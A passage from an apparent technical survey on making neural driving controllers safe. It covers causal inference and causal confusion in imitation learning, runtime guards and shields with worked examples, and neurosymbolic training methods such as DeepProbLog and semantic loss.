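An intervention, written do(slow mode = on), replaces the second equation with "slow mode = on" and leaves the others as they were. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from glare to slow mode. Glare still occurs on 20% of approaches, so

P(near miss | do(on)) = 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%
P(near miss | do(off)) = 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.4%

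In the recorded data, the risk is more than twice as high when slow mode is on, even though turning it on halves the risk. For larger graphs, a set of rules called the do-calculus determines whether the graph and the recorded data are enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. Chiatti and colleagues stress that guarantees from a causal model hold only if the model is correct.

A counterfactual concerns a single past event. Suppose the car had a near miss in glare with slow mode off, and an investigator asks whether slow mode would have prevented it. She uses what happened to narrow down the noise terms, sets slow mode to "on", and recalculates the outcome with the same noise.

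Her answer depends on how the noise determines near misses. Let U₃ be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that in glare a near miss happens when U₃ is below 0.08 with slow mode off, or below 0.04 with it on. Slow mode would then have prevented this near miss with probability one half. But slow mode might instead prevent all the original near misses and cause different ones, for instance by encouraging pedestrians to step out, in which case it would certainly have prevented this one. Both versions give the same rates of 8% and 4%, so we could not tell which is right even from a perfect experiment on slow mode.

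### Causal confusion in learned drivers

A neural network can also confuse observing a variable with setting it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive by copying a human's recorded actions. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well, but when driving, only the second brakes for pedestrians, because the first has learned to brake when the light is already on.

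Ordinary testing can easily miss this fault. Suppose that in 1,000 frames the driver brakes once, for 50 frames, and the light follows the brake with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the driver's behavior in 998 frames. One of the two mismatches is the frame in which braking should begin. When the network drives, it never starts to brake, so the light never comes on.

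De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five standard control tasks: a car climbing a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They gave some networks an extra input, the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better but played worse.

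In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, a network given the car's past path predicted the recorded actions better than one without it. But it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4, with wide variation).

Their remedy searches for the variables that really cause the expert's actions:

1. Describe each situation by n separate variables. Each may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ possible graphs.
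2. Train one network for all these graphs by hiding a random selection of variables each time and telling the network which ones are hidden.
3. Let the network act with different selections hidden, and record its total reward in each run.
4. Estimate from the rewards how much each variable helps or harms, and keep the best selection.

The third step is an intervention because the network's own actions determine what it sees. On the hill and robot tasks, the method identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. In two of the three Atari games, it did as well as a comparable network without the extra input. In another version, an expert says what she would do when the candidate networks disagree. This version worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the games.

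For a car, the third step would mean letting possibly confused networks drive, so it should be done in a simulator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out further limits. The tests used simplified settings with a deliberately added nuisance variable, and the number of graphs grows exponentially. The paper's own method, which needs only recordings, targets networks that copy the previous action.

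*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) still identifies causal confusion as the cause of end-to-end driving networks' poor performance once they control the car. Its remedy relies less on the expert's exact path and more on the perception system's output. The resulting network outperformed earlier ones on Bench2Drive, a demanding simulated driving test, with a mean success rate of 48.64%.

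### What robustness requires

Hiding the brake light protects a network against one misleading cue. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it copes with a very large set of distribution shifts. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent's decision does not change the surroundings that determine how good the decision is. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a car usually does not.
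- The best decision depends on how likely different surroundings are.
- The agent decides well after every local intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

For almost all such tasks, anyone who knows the agent's goal and can observe its decisions under these shifts can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the outcome. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are always optimal. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the error grows in proportion to the gap, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak causal links.

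The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose braking costs 1 unit and driving into a person costs 1,000. The outsider wants to know p, the probability that someone is at the crossing if the school sends its pupils home early. She tells the agent that the school has done so with probability q, and that otherwise police have cleared the crossing. At q = 0 the agent drives on, and at q = 1 it brakes. Where it switches, the two costs are equal:

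1 = 1,000 × q × p

If the agent starts braking at q = 0.005, then p = 0.2. The outsider can repeat the calculation for a school that keeps its pupils in. If the two probabilities differ, the school's decision influences whether someone is at the crossing. The full proof works backwards through the graph in this way, from the variables that directly affect the outcome to their causes.

The theorem does not show that today's trained networks contain causal models. The image classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues tested became less accurate as distortion grew, so they are far from meeting the third condition. The theorem also concerns an agent's behaviour. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that an outsider may be able to reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions even if the agent uses no such model internally. The post also objects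 that real agents have to discover a change through their sensors, while the agent in the theorem learns of it directly.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their surroundings, as when a car's position in a lane changes how others drive. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average over a set of tasks. One can infer the approximate effects of such an agent's actions from its behaviour, but generally not the answers to counterfactual questions. The agent also need not learn distinctions that the tasks never test.

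For safety, the theorem is most useful in its contrapositive form. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts. Recording more driving in the same way would not help.

### Uses in safety work

Causal models already help engineers estimate the effect of a design change. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) tested four automated drivers in CARLA, a driving simulator. They checked whether each driver does equally well in a different car. The simulator multiplies a driver's score by 1 for no infraction, by 0.7 for running a red light and by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Switching from a Lincoln saloon to a tiny BMW Isetta lowered this multiplier by about 0.11 on average for both learned drivers, which had trained only in the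 Lincoln. The other two drivers, which received exact positions from the simulator, did about as well in either car.

The estimates hardly changed when each car drove a different half of the routes, so engineers may be able to reuse existing logs instead of running a matched experiment. But this was an easy case, because the researchers chose which car drove each route and nothing else influenced the choice.

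In a harder test, Foster and colleagues compared the speed of two simulator versions without traffic records. Heavy traffic lengthens a simulated journey and slows the computer. They therefore used route length as an instrument, a variable that affects the journey time but is unrelated to the hidden traffic. They divided route length's effect on computing time by its effect on simulated time. For one driver, this gave 4.5 seconds of computing per simulated second in the old version and 6.8 in the new one. Recording the traffic and adjusting for it gave 4.5 and 6.7. But ignoring traffic also gave 4.5 for the old version, so this case is a weak test of how well the method removes a large bias.

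Causal graphs can also guide the choice of test scenarios. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. After each run, their program learns a graph that links the positions of other vehicles, the car's actions and any collision. It then mostly alters the vehicles with the largest estimated effects, and keeps scenarios that reveal new combinations of arrows. The program needed 32 scenarios on average to find the first critical one, compared with 72 for the best rival method. It also found 98 different kinds of violation, compared with 42. The second comparison is less convincing, because Tang and colleagues use the same learned graphs to guide the search and to decide which violations count as different.

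According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the cause of a failure is hard to find because a small fault in an early component may become visible only in a later one. In a simulator, engineers can rerun the failure and change one thing at a time. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets two goals for such an analysis: reproducing similar failures and finding the smallest change that avoids them. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also consider how far each input has to move. They tried their method on neural controllers in two driving simulators.

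Such methods need a scenario that engineers can replay, and an incident on a real road may not provide one. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) therefore describes a method that uses only the recording of the incident. It produces a ranked list of possible causes, which engineers still have to check.

### Where the graph comes from

All these calculations depend on the graph. Suppose the second variable in the slow-mode table were image blur instead of glare, with the same numbers. If blur makes the software switch on slow mode, the earlier calculation is right and slow mode halves the risk. But if slow mode changes the camera's exposure and so causes the blur, the engineers should compare the raw totals instead of adjusting for blur, and slow mode more than doubles the risk. The same 10,000 approaches can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on the direction of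 the arrow between blur and slow mode, which the table does not show.

Engineers usually settle such questions from their knowledge of the system. Foster and colleagues drew their graph from the simulator's documentation and their own expertise. Every arrow they left out is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. Data can refute some graphs, because a missing arrow may imply that two variables are independent. But several graphs often pass every such test.

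Causal discovery programs try to learn the graph from data, but they also need assumptions. The method that Tang and colleagues used assumes that every effect is linear and that the noise does not follow a bell curve, although they say that relationships in driving are often non-linear. Other programs infer arrows by testing which variables are independent of each other. De Haan and colleagues checked this approach on the hill task, where two variables caused the expert's action and a third did not. Once the previous situation and action were known, none of the three added much information about the expert's next action, so such a program would have classified none of them as a cause. Experiments can resolve such cases, but an experiment in a simulator reveals the simulator's causal structure, which may differ from the road's.

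Camera images pose a further difficulty because pixels are not useful causal variables, since changing one pixel does not move a pedestrian. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables and the graph together, but the images alone do not determine either. A network could describe a scene by the person's distance and the car's speed, or by two different mixtures of the two, and reproduce the images equally well. Proofs that a method will find the right variables rely on strong conditions, such as data from separate interventions on each variable or limits on how the variables produce the image.

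De Haan and colleagues' remedy worked less well when they mixed the variables of the hill task together. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. Hiding one of the mixed variables removed part of a true cause along with part of the misleading cue.

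## Guards that check a neural controller while it runs

Engineers can check each of a neural controller's commands before the car carries it out, even if they never find out which parts of an image the controller reacts to. A guard consists of a monitor, which checks whether the next command is safe, and a simple backup controller, which takes over if it is not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in autonomous machines.

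The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a guard the US Air Force had installed less than two years earlier, then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It worked without any information about why the pilot had stopped responding. Similarly, the safety proof for a guard around a neural network does not depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

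### Switching while recovery is still possible

A guard that waits for a violation acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 15 metres to stop under the stopping-distance rule, including the distance it travels before the brakes take effect. At 12 metres from an occupied crossing, it can stop in time only if the brakes take effect almost at once. The guard therefore has to switch at 15 metres, while the car is still in no danger.

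The Simplex architecture generalizes this design. As *Certified Control* (2021) describes it, the designer first defines a safe region, which excludes collisions, and then a smaller recovery region, from which the backup can always keep the system safe. Control switches to the backup at the boundary of the recovery region. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers often move the switching point further inward by the distance the system could travel before the next check. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a complex main controller with a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

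The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane cannot, so its backup might circle in clear airspace. Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance, or the guard can simulate the backup's manoeuvre before each command and check that it ends safely. Simulation copes better with complex machines and changing surroundings, but its forecasts become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the proof that the backup is safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one of their case studies, a neural control system provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although its networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

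Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the car is back inside the boundary, the network may steer it out again at once, and control will flip back and forth. Some guards therefore keep control until the car meets a separate condition, such as having stopped. Others never switch controllers but change each unsafe command as little as possible. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that such filters can make the controls chatter, while a Simplex guard restricts the network to the certified recovery region. To enlarge that region, they gave a mobile robot several backup controllers and switched among them as it drove. The robot stayed safe under a network trained by imitation, even when the researchers injected faults.

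### Shields worked out in advance

One formula describes the recovery region of a braking car, but for more complicated rules, a program can compute the region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents such a method for controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. In one example, the controller has to learn when to open the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank so that heating uses little energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

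1. The engineers write these rules in temporal logic, and a program converts them into a diagram of states and permitted moves.
2. They add a coarse model of the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model leaves out the heater because it does not affect safety.
3. The program combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. The environment chooses how the water level changes, and the controller chooses the valve position. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule.
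4. The program solves the game backwards. It marks the losing states, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
5. The result is a shield, a guard that allows an action only if every outcome possible in the model is an unmarked state.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away after the valve closes.

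A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace unsafe choices afterwards. It also works during training, when a learning controller would otherwise try dangerous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented every safety violation and left the controller's performance unchanged.

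The shield has to stay in place after training. If the controller receives the normal reward whenever the shield corrects it, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe actions. Penalising those proposals helps, but does not guarantee that they disappear.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the surroundings. If a burst pipe filled the tank faster than the model allows, this would count as a win for the controller in the game, and the shield would then permit every action. This is logically sound because the proof covers only tanks that match the model, but engineers need a separate alarm for when a tank stops matching it.

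### Shields that accept a small risk

In such a game, a person on the kerb would always step out, so the shield would never let a car pass at a normal speed. Probabilistic shields instead allow a small, stated risk.

Common shields block any action that raises the risk by more than a set amount. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. For example, if a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1%, a car can take a 1% risk beside each of 20 parked vans, which gives it an 18% chance of an accident overall.

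They also proved that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and never interfere with a controller that already does so. Suppose roadworks send the car down Street A or Street B with equal probability. On either street it can overtake a bus, with a 2% risk of an accident, or wait behind it at no risk. The limit for the trip is 1%. A controller that overtakes on only one of the streets has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but one that overtakes on both has a total risk of 2%. On Street A, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on Street B. Allowing overtaking on both streets therefore lets the unsafe controller through, while forbidding it on either street interferes with a safe controller that overtakes only there.

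Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield that settles on one set of permitted actions. It starts with only the safest actions. After each run, it adds actions the controller proposed, provided that even the riskiest controller permitted by the larger set would stay within the risk limit. The table shows results for controllers trained without regard to safety. Each cell gives the risk of a bad outcome, followed by the share of the controller's actions that the shield allowed.

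| Simulated task and risk limit | No shield | Classical shield | Common probabilistic shield | New shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24% | 0%, allows 21% | 24%, allows all | 16%, allows 54% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91% | 0%, allows 16% | 14%, allows 92% | 19.7%, allows 73% |
| Power management, 5% | 48% | 0%, allows 77% | 48%, allows all | 4.7%, allows 84% |

In the larger drone task, the common shield did better on both counts, but nothing guaranteed that, and in the other two tasks it had no effect. All these shields require the true probabilities of each action's outcomes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that estimates them during training instead. In most environments, it led to about as many violations as a shield that had the true values from the start. In some, the controller's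 rewards dropped after each shield update until it adapted. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the model from samples, but allows for a range of probabilities where the data leave them uncertain.

### Shields with unreliable perception

The shields described so far receive the true state of their surroundings. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) studied shields that have to rely on a neural network's output instead. They used labelled data to estimate a range for each of the network's error rates. Their shield tracks every belief about the surroundings that is consistent with those ranges, and allows an action only if it is probably safe under all of these beliefs.

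Their worked example can be adapted to the crossing. Suppose the probability that the crossing is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the detector reports "clear". It gives this report with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the crossing is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the crossing is clear is between 0.54 and 0.87. If the shield requires at least 0.6, the car must brake, because the probability could be as low as 0.54. A shield that used only the midpoints would calculate 0.73 and let the car drive on.

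In one test, a simulated aircraft had to follow a runway's centre line for 20 steps, with perception errors taken from a real camera system. The table compares three shields, each set to minimise failures and tested over 200 runs.

| Information the shield uses | Left the safe area | Shield blocked every action | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All reports, with single estimates of the error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
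| All reports, with ranges for the error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Given the true position, the underlying shield would have allowed only actions that kept the simulated aircraft in the safe area. The failures therefore came from perception, and even the best of these shields would be useless on a real runway. In a separate comparison using other perception data, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5% of runs and blocked every action in 85.5%, while the shield with ranges failed in 32% and blocked every action in 46%. Perception caused far fewer problems in a pole-balancing task, where each report almost identified the true state and every shield finished safely in 97–99% of runs.

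The formal guarantee also weakens with time. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The aircraft did better in tests at that setting, staying in the safe area in 66% of runs. But a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, and even a guarantee of 99.9999% per decision would allow a 3.5% chance of failure over that hour.

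### Guards in products and standards

Aviation has gone furthest in making guards part of its rules. ASTM F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses guarding complex functions with components that engineers can assure conventionally. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the checks and the emergency response can introduce hazards of their own, so the assurance case must cover them as well as the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a near-term route to certifying learned controllers, but say engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

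In cars, the most prominent example is the driving software that NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says an end-to-end neural network does the core driving, while a classical software stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and safety limits. On its product page, the company describes the classical stack as safety-certified, with its own perception. According to TechDefused, a trade site, a "policy and safety evaluator" selects which stack is active. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani lists assessments by two German inspection companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. Kani also reports that the CLA earned the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety programme, tested in 2025.

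These descriptions leave out how the evaluator chooses between the stacks, how often it switches, how often each stack fails, and how often both miss the same person. The Euro NCAP score covers crash protection as well as driver assistance, so it does not isolate the benefit of having two stacks. The system in the CLA assists a human driver, who remains a further safeguard.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe *GURU*, a system from the American company MSBAI that applies the same division of authority to engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. On 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the system raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%. This is evidence that the automation is useful,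 but not that dangerous failures are rare. Grosvenor and colleagues say that their applications differ in maturity, and that several parts of the nuclear reactor application remain research goals.

They also argue that a model's confidence in its answer cannot replace an independent check, because the confidence can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer. In their airflow work, the physics program provides that check. A car has no comparable program to confirm whether a person is at the crossing.

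### When both channels miss the same person

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a drone has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace, or geofence. A conventional navigation system can determine its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither system needs machine learning, so engineers can assure the whole guard by established methods. By contrast, a guard that protects pedestrians has to find them first, which usually takes a learned detector.

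A guard that shares the controller's detector misses the same people. Suppose instead that the guard has its own detector, that each detector misses one person in 1,000, and that the guard's detector misses a tenth of the people the controller's detector misses. Both then miss the same person on one demand in 10,000, so the car fails at least that often, regardless of what has been proved about the braking program. The bound of pA × pB does not cover a guard with a learned detector, so it cannot lower this figure.

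In this example, the second detector makes the car ten times safer, rather than the thousand times safer it would be if the detectors' errors were independent. A joint miss rate of one in a million would require the guard's detector to miss no more than one in 1,000 of the people the first detector misses. To support that with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 cases in which the first detector missed a person and the guard's detector found them, with no case in which both missed. Collecting these cases would take about three million demands, and engineers would need some other way to know that a person was there.

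Using different sensors does not solve the problem if the software combines their data badly. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the software's output would not have had a correct prediction either.

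### False alarms and abrupt braking

Making the guard more sensitive reduces misses but causes more needless braking. Suppose the guard uses two detectors like the one in the running example, each of which misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty approaches, and their errors are independent. If the guard brakes when either detector raises an alarm, it misses one person in 10,000 but brakes on about 4% of empty approaches. If it brakes only when both do, it brakes on 0.04% of empty approaches but misses almost 2% of people.

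A guard also acts late by design, so it tends to act harshly. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system recognises a cardboard box on the road and plans to drive over it. The guard detects only an unclassified obstacle and brakes hard. Braking is not always the right response. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions. A stationary car can also be a hazard. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

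To avoid needless interventions, the main controller has to account for the guard when it plans. Suppose the network brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to stop exactly at the edge of the crossing. At speed v it needs v²/4 metres. The guard's stopping distance, with its half-second delay and harder braking, is 0.5v + v²/10 metres. This is the longer distance below 3.3 m/s (12 km/h), so the guard would start braking hard 2.8 metres from the crossing, even though the car was about to stop in time. The network can avoid this by stopping 42 centimetres earlier. In other situations, the controller may have to choose a slower manoeuvre because a faster one, though also safe, would trigger the guard.

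### Separate sensors, simpler models and narrower conditions

One remedy is to give the guard its own sensors and a simpler model of the road. To predict people's movements, the main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and even detect where people are looking. The guard can treat everything as an object and surround it with a cautious "safety box". This approach would have suited the Arizona crash, where the sensors detected the woman early but the software could not classify her consistently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn, however, that it is hard to show the simpler model is more trustworthy. It is also hard to run two models side by side without false alarms whenever they disagree.

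They also propose a middle layer, modelled on nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second intervenes gently to keep it within limits, and a third shuts it down. In a car, the middle layer could use its own learned perception and change lanes early to avoid the cardboard box. It would not need a very low failure rate, because its job would be to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept. The emergency system would still have to detect anyone the other two missed.

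The perception system could also compare what it detects with what it predicted. If a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, something may be hiding it, such as a white truck against a bright sky. The car can then slow down or change lanes before any detector has found the truck. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest assurance from this, so they would still keep the emergency system.

The strongest guarantees become possible when a system operates in narrower conditions. A shuttle bus needs learned perception if it shares the road with pedestrians. If it runs on a dedicated, isolated track instead, conventional software can guard it as reliably as a drone inside a geofence. But the operator has to build the track and keep people off it, and the bus can no longer serve ordinary streets.

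## Training neural networks with logical rules

When a car has to rely on a learned detector, engineers can also try to improve the detector by training it with rules they know to be true. A network either follows a rule or breaks it, but training adjusts weights in small steps and requires a score that improves gradually, which probability can provide.

### Adding digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming language that joins a logic program to a neural network. In the paper's main example, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and must add them. The training labels give only the sum of each pair, not the individual digits.

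1. For each image, the network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The ten probabilities add up to 1.
2. A logic program states that if the first image shows X and the second shows Y, the answer is X + Y. A programmer writes this rule, and training does not change it.
3. For each possible answer, the system finds all the pairs of digits that produce it.
4. It multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds up the results.

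Suppose the first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2, while the second is a 0 with probability 0.3 and a 1 with probability 0.7. Then

P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

This calculation is called weighted model counting. A "model" is one complete choice of which basic facts are true, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. The count adds up the weights of all the models in which the answer holds. Multiplying assumes that the two digits are independent once the network has processed the images. Marra and colleagues point out that this assumption is optional, because a program can also include a shared cause, such as glare affecting two detectors on a car.

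If the correct sum is 1, training should raise its probability above 0.62. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.7 times as much, and the same increase for a 1 raises it by 0.3 times as much. These two numbers are part of the gradient at the network's outputs, which the usual training algorithm uses to work out how to change the weights.

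By Bayes' rule, given that the sum is 1, the probability that the first image is a 0 rises from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and the probability that the second is a 1 rises from 0.7 to the same value. Training moves the network's outputs towards these figures, so a single label corrects both readings. If the network had given 0 and 1 equal probabilities on both images, the label would have changed nothing, because 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 would have been equally likely. An example with the label 0 breaks the tie, since only two zeros add up to 0. If no label breaks such ties, the network can learn the wrong meanings for its symbols.

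Manhaeve and colleagues compared their system, DeepProbLog, with an ordinary network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums of two digits. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. A better-designed ordinary network, which processed the two images separately, came closer but still did worse than DeepProbLog. With a small change to its program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, which the ordinary network could not do. DeepProbLog was somewhat less accurate on these longer sums because it had to read six digits, and a network that reads 99% of digits correctly gets all six right only 94% of the time. In another test, a network learned when to swap two numbers in a sorting program. After the network was trained on lists of only two numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error.

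### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

Rules can also restrict a network's outputs. Suppose the pedestrian detector has two separate outputs, 0.7 for "person on the crossing" and 0.6 for "crossing clear". Exactly one of these statements must be true.

Fuzzy logic treats a network's output scores as degrees of truth. Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known method, use it to measure how badly the outputs break a rule, and training then reduces the violation. The size of the penalty depends on which version of fuzzy logic the engineers choose. If "occupied" and "clear" have scores of 0.6 and 0.7 in some order, the statement that the crossing is both occupied and clear has a truth value of 0.6 if "and" takes the smaller score, 0.42 if it multiplies them, and 0.3 if it adds them and subtracts 1. Degrees of truth also behave differently from probabilities. If "person" has a score of 0.5 and "or"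 takes the larger score, "person or no person" has a truth value of only 0.5, although its probability is 1.

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule:

0.7 × (1 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.7) × 0.6 = 0.46

The penalty is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78, and it reaches zero only when the outputs are certain to satisfy the rule. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which works with a fixed list of yes-or-no statements. DeepProbLog can also express general rules, such as one that applies to any two images.

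Both penalties only encourage the detector to follow the rule. Training can accept violations in exchange for better performance elsewhere, and nothing enforces the rule on new images. If the trained detector satisfies the rule in 99.9% of frames and processes ten frames a second, it violates the rule once every 100 seconds on average.

A constraint layer enforces the rule by giving forbidden outputs zero probability. If the detector's two outputs are independent, the probabilities are 0.28 for person only, 0.18 for clear only, 0.42 for both and 0.12 for neither. The layer removes the last two and rescales the others to add up to 1, which gives a 61% chance of a person and a 39% chance of a clear crossing. Because the layer stays in place after training, the detector can never report both or neither. Chiatti and colleagues mention a similar technique that forces a language model's output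 to follow a given grammar.

| Method | Role of the rule in training | Role of the rule in use | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy penalty | Penalises outputs by degree of violation | None, unless engineers add a check | Nothing about new outputs |
| Semantic loss | Penalises outputs by probability of violation | None, unless engineers add a check | Nothing about new outputs |
| DeepProbLog | Connects the network's outputs to the labelled answer | Calculates the answer from the network's outputs | The answer follows from the program and those outputs |
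| Constraint layer | Removes forbidden combinations | Removes forbidden combinations | No output breaks the rule |

None of these methods guarantees that the detector is right. If a person is on the crossing but the outputs are 0.05 for "person" and 0.95 for "clear", the semantic loss is only 0.10, and a constraint layer raises the probability of the wrong answer. The layer would enforce a bad rule, such as "nothing with wheels is a pedestrian", as strictly as a good one.

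### The cost of counting

To rescale the probabilities, a constraint layer has to add up the weights of all the permitted combinations. DeepProbLog and semantic loss need the same kind of sum. Two images of digits have 100 possible combinations, but the six images in two three-digit numbers have a million. Computing such a sum exactly is called weighted model counting, and it is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas a SAT solver has to find only one.

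DeepProbLog reduces the repeated work by compiling the rule into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that it can reuse whenever the network's probabilities change. Each use takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but that size can grow exponentially. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers.

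Graphics processors handled such circuits poorly because the usual software worked through the nodes one at a time. KLay merges duplicate nodes and sorts the nodes into layers that each depend only on the one before, so the processor can calculate a whole layer at once. In a task that involved finding paths on a 12 × 12 map, the circuit had 1.1 million nodes. One training step through it, for 128 examples, took 11.5 seconds with the faster of two node-by-node versions and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the circuit was no longer the slowest part.

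For two-digit addition, one pass through the training data took 323 seconds with DeepProbLog's own circuits and 1.25 seconds with KLay. Much of this gain comes from processing many examples together, since KLay took only 2.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. Even with KLay, however, the circuit for three-digit numbers is 80 times as large as the one for two-digit numbers.

Other methods avoid the full count:

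- **Keeping the likeliest cases.** Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog, keeps only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer. With k = 1, it would keep 0 + 1 in the digit example and estimate P(sum = 1) as 0.56 instead of 0.62.
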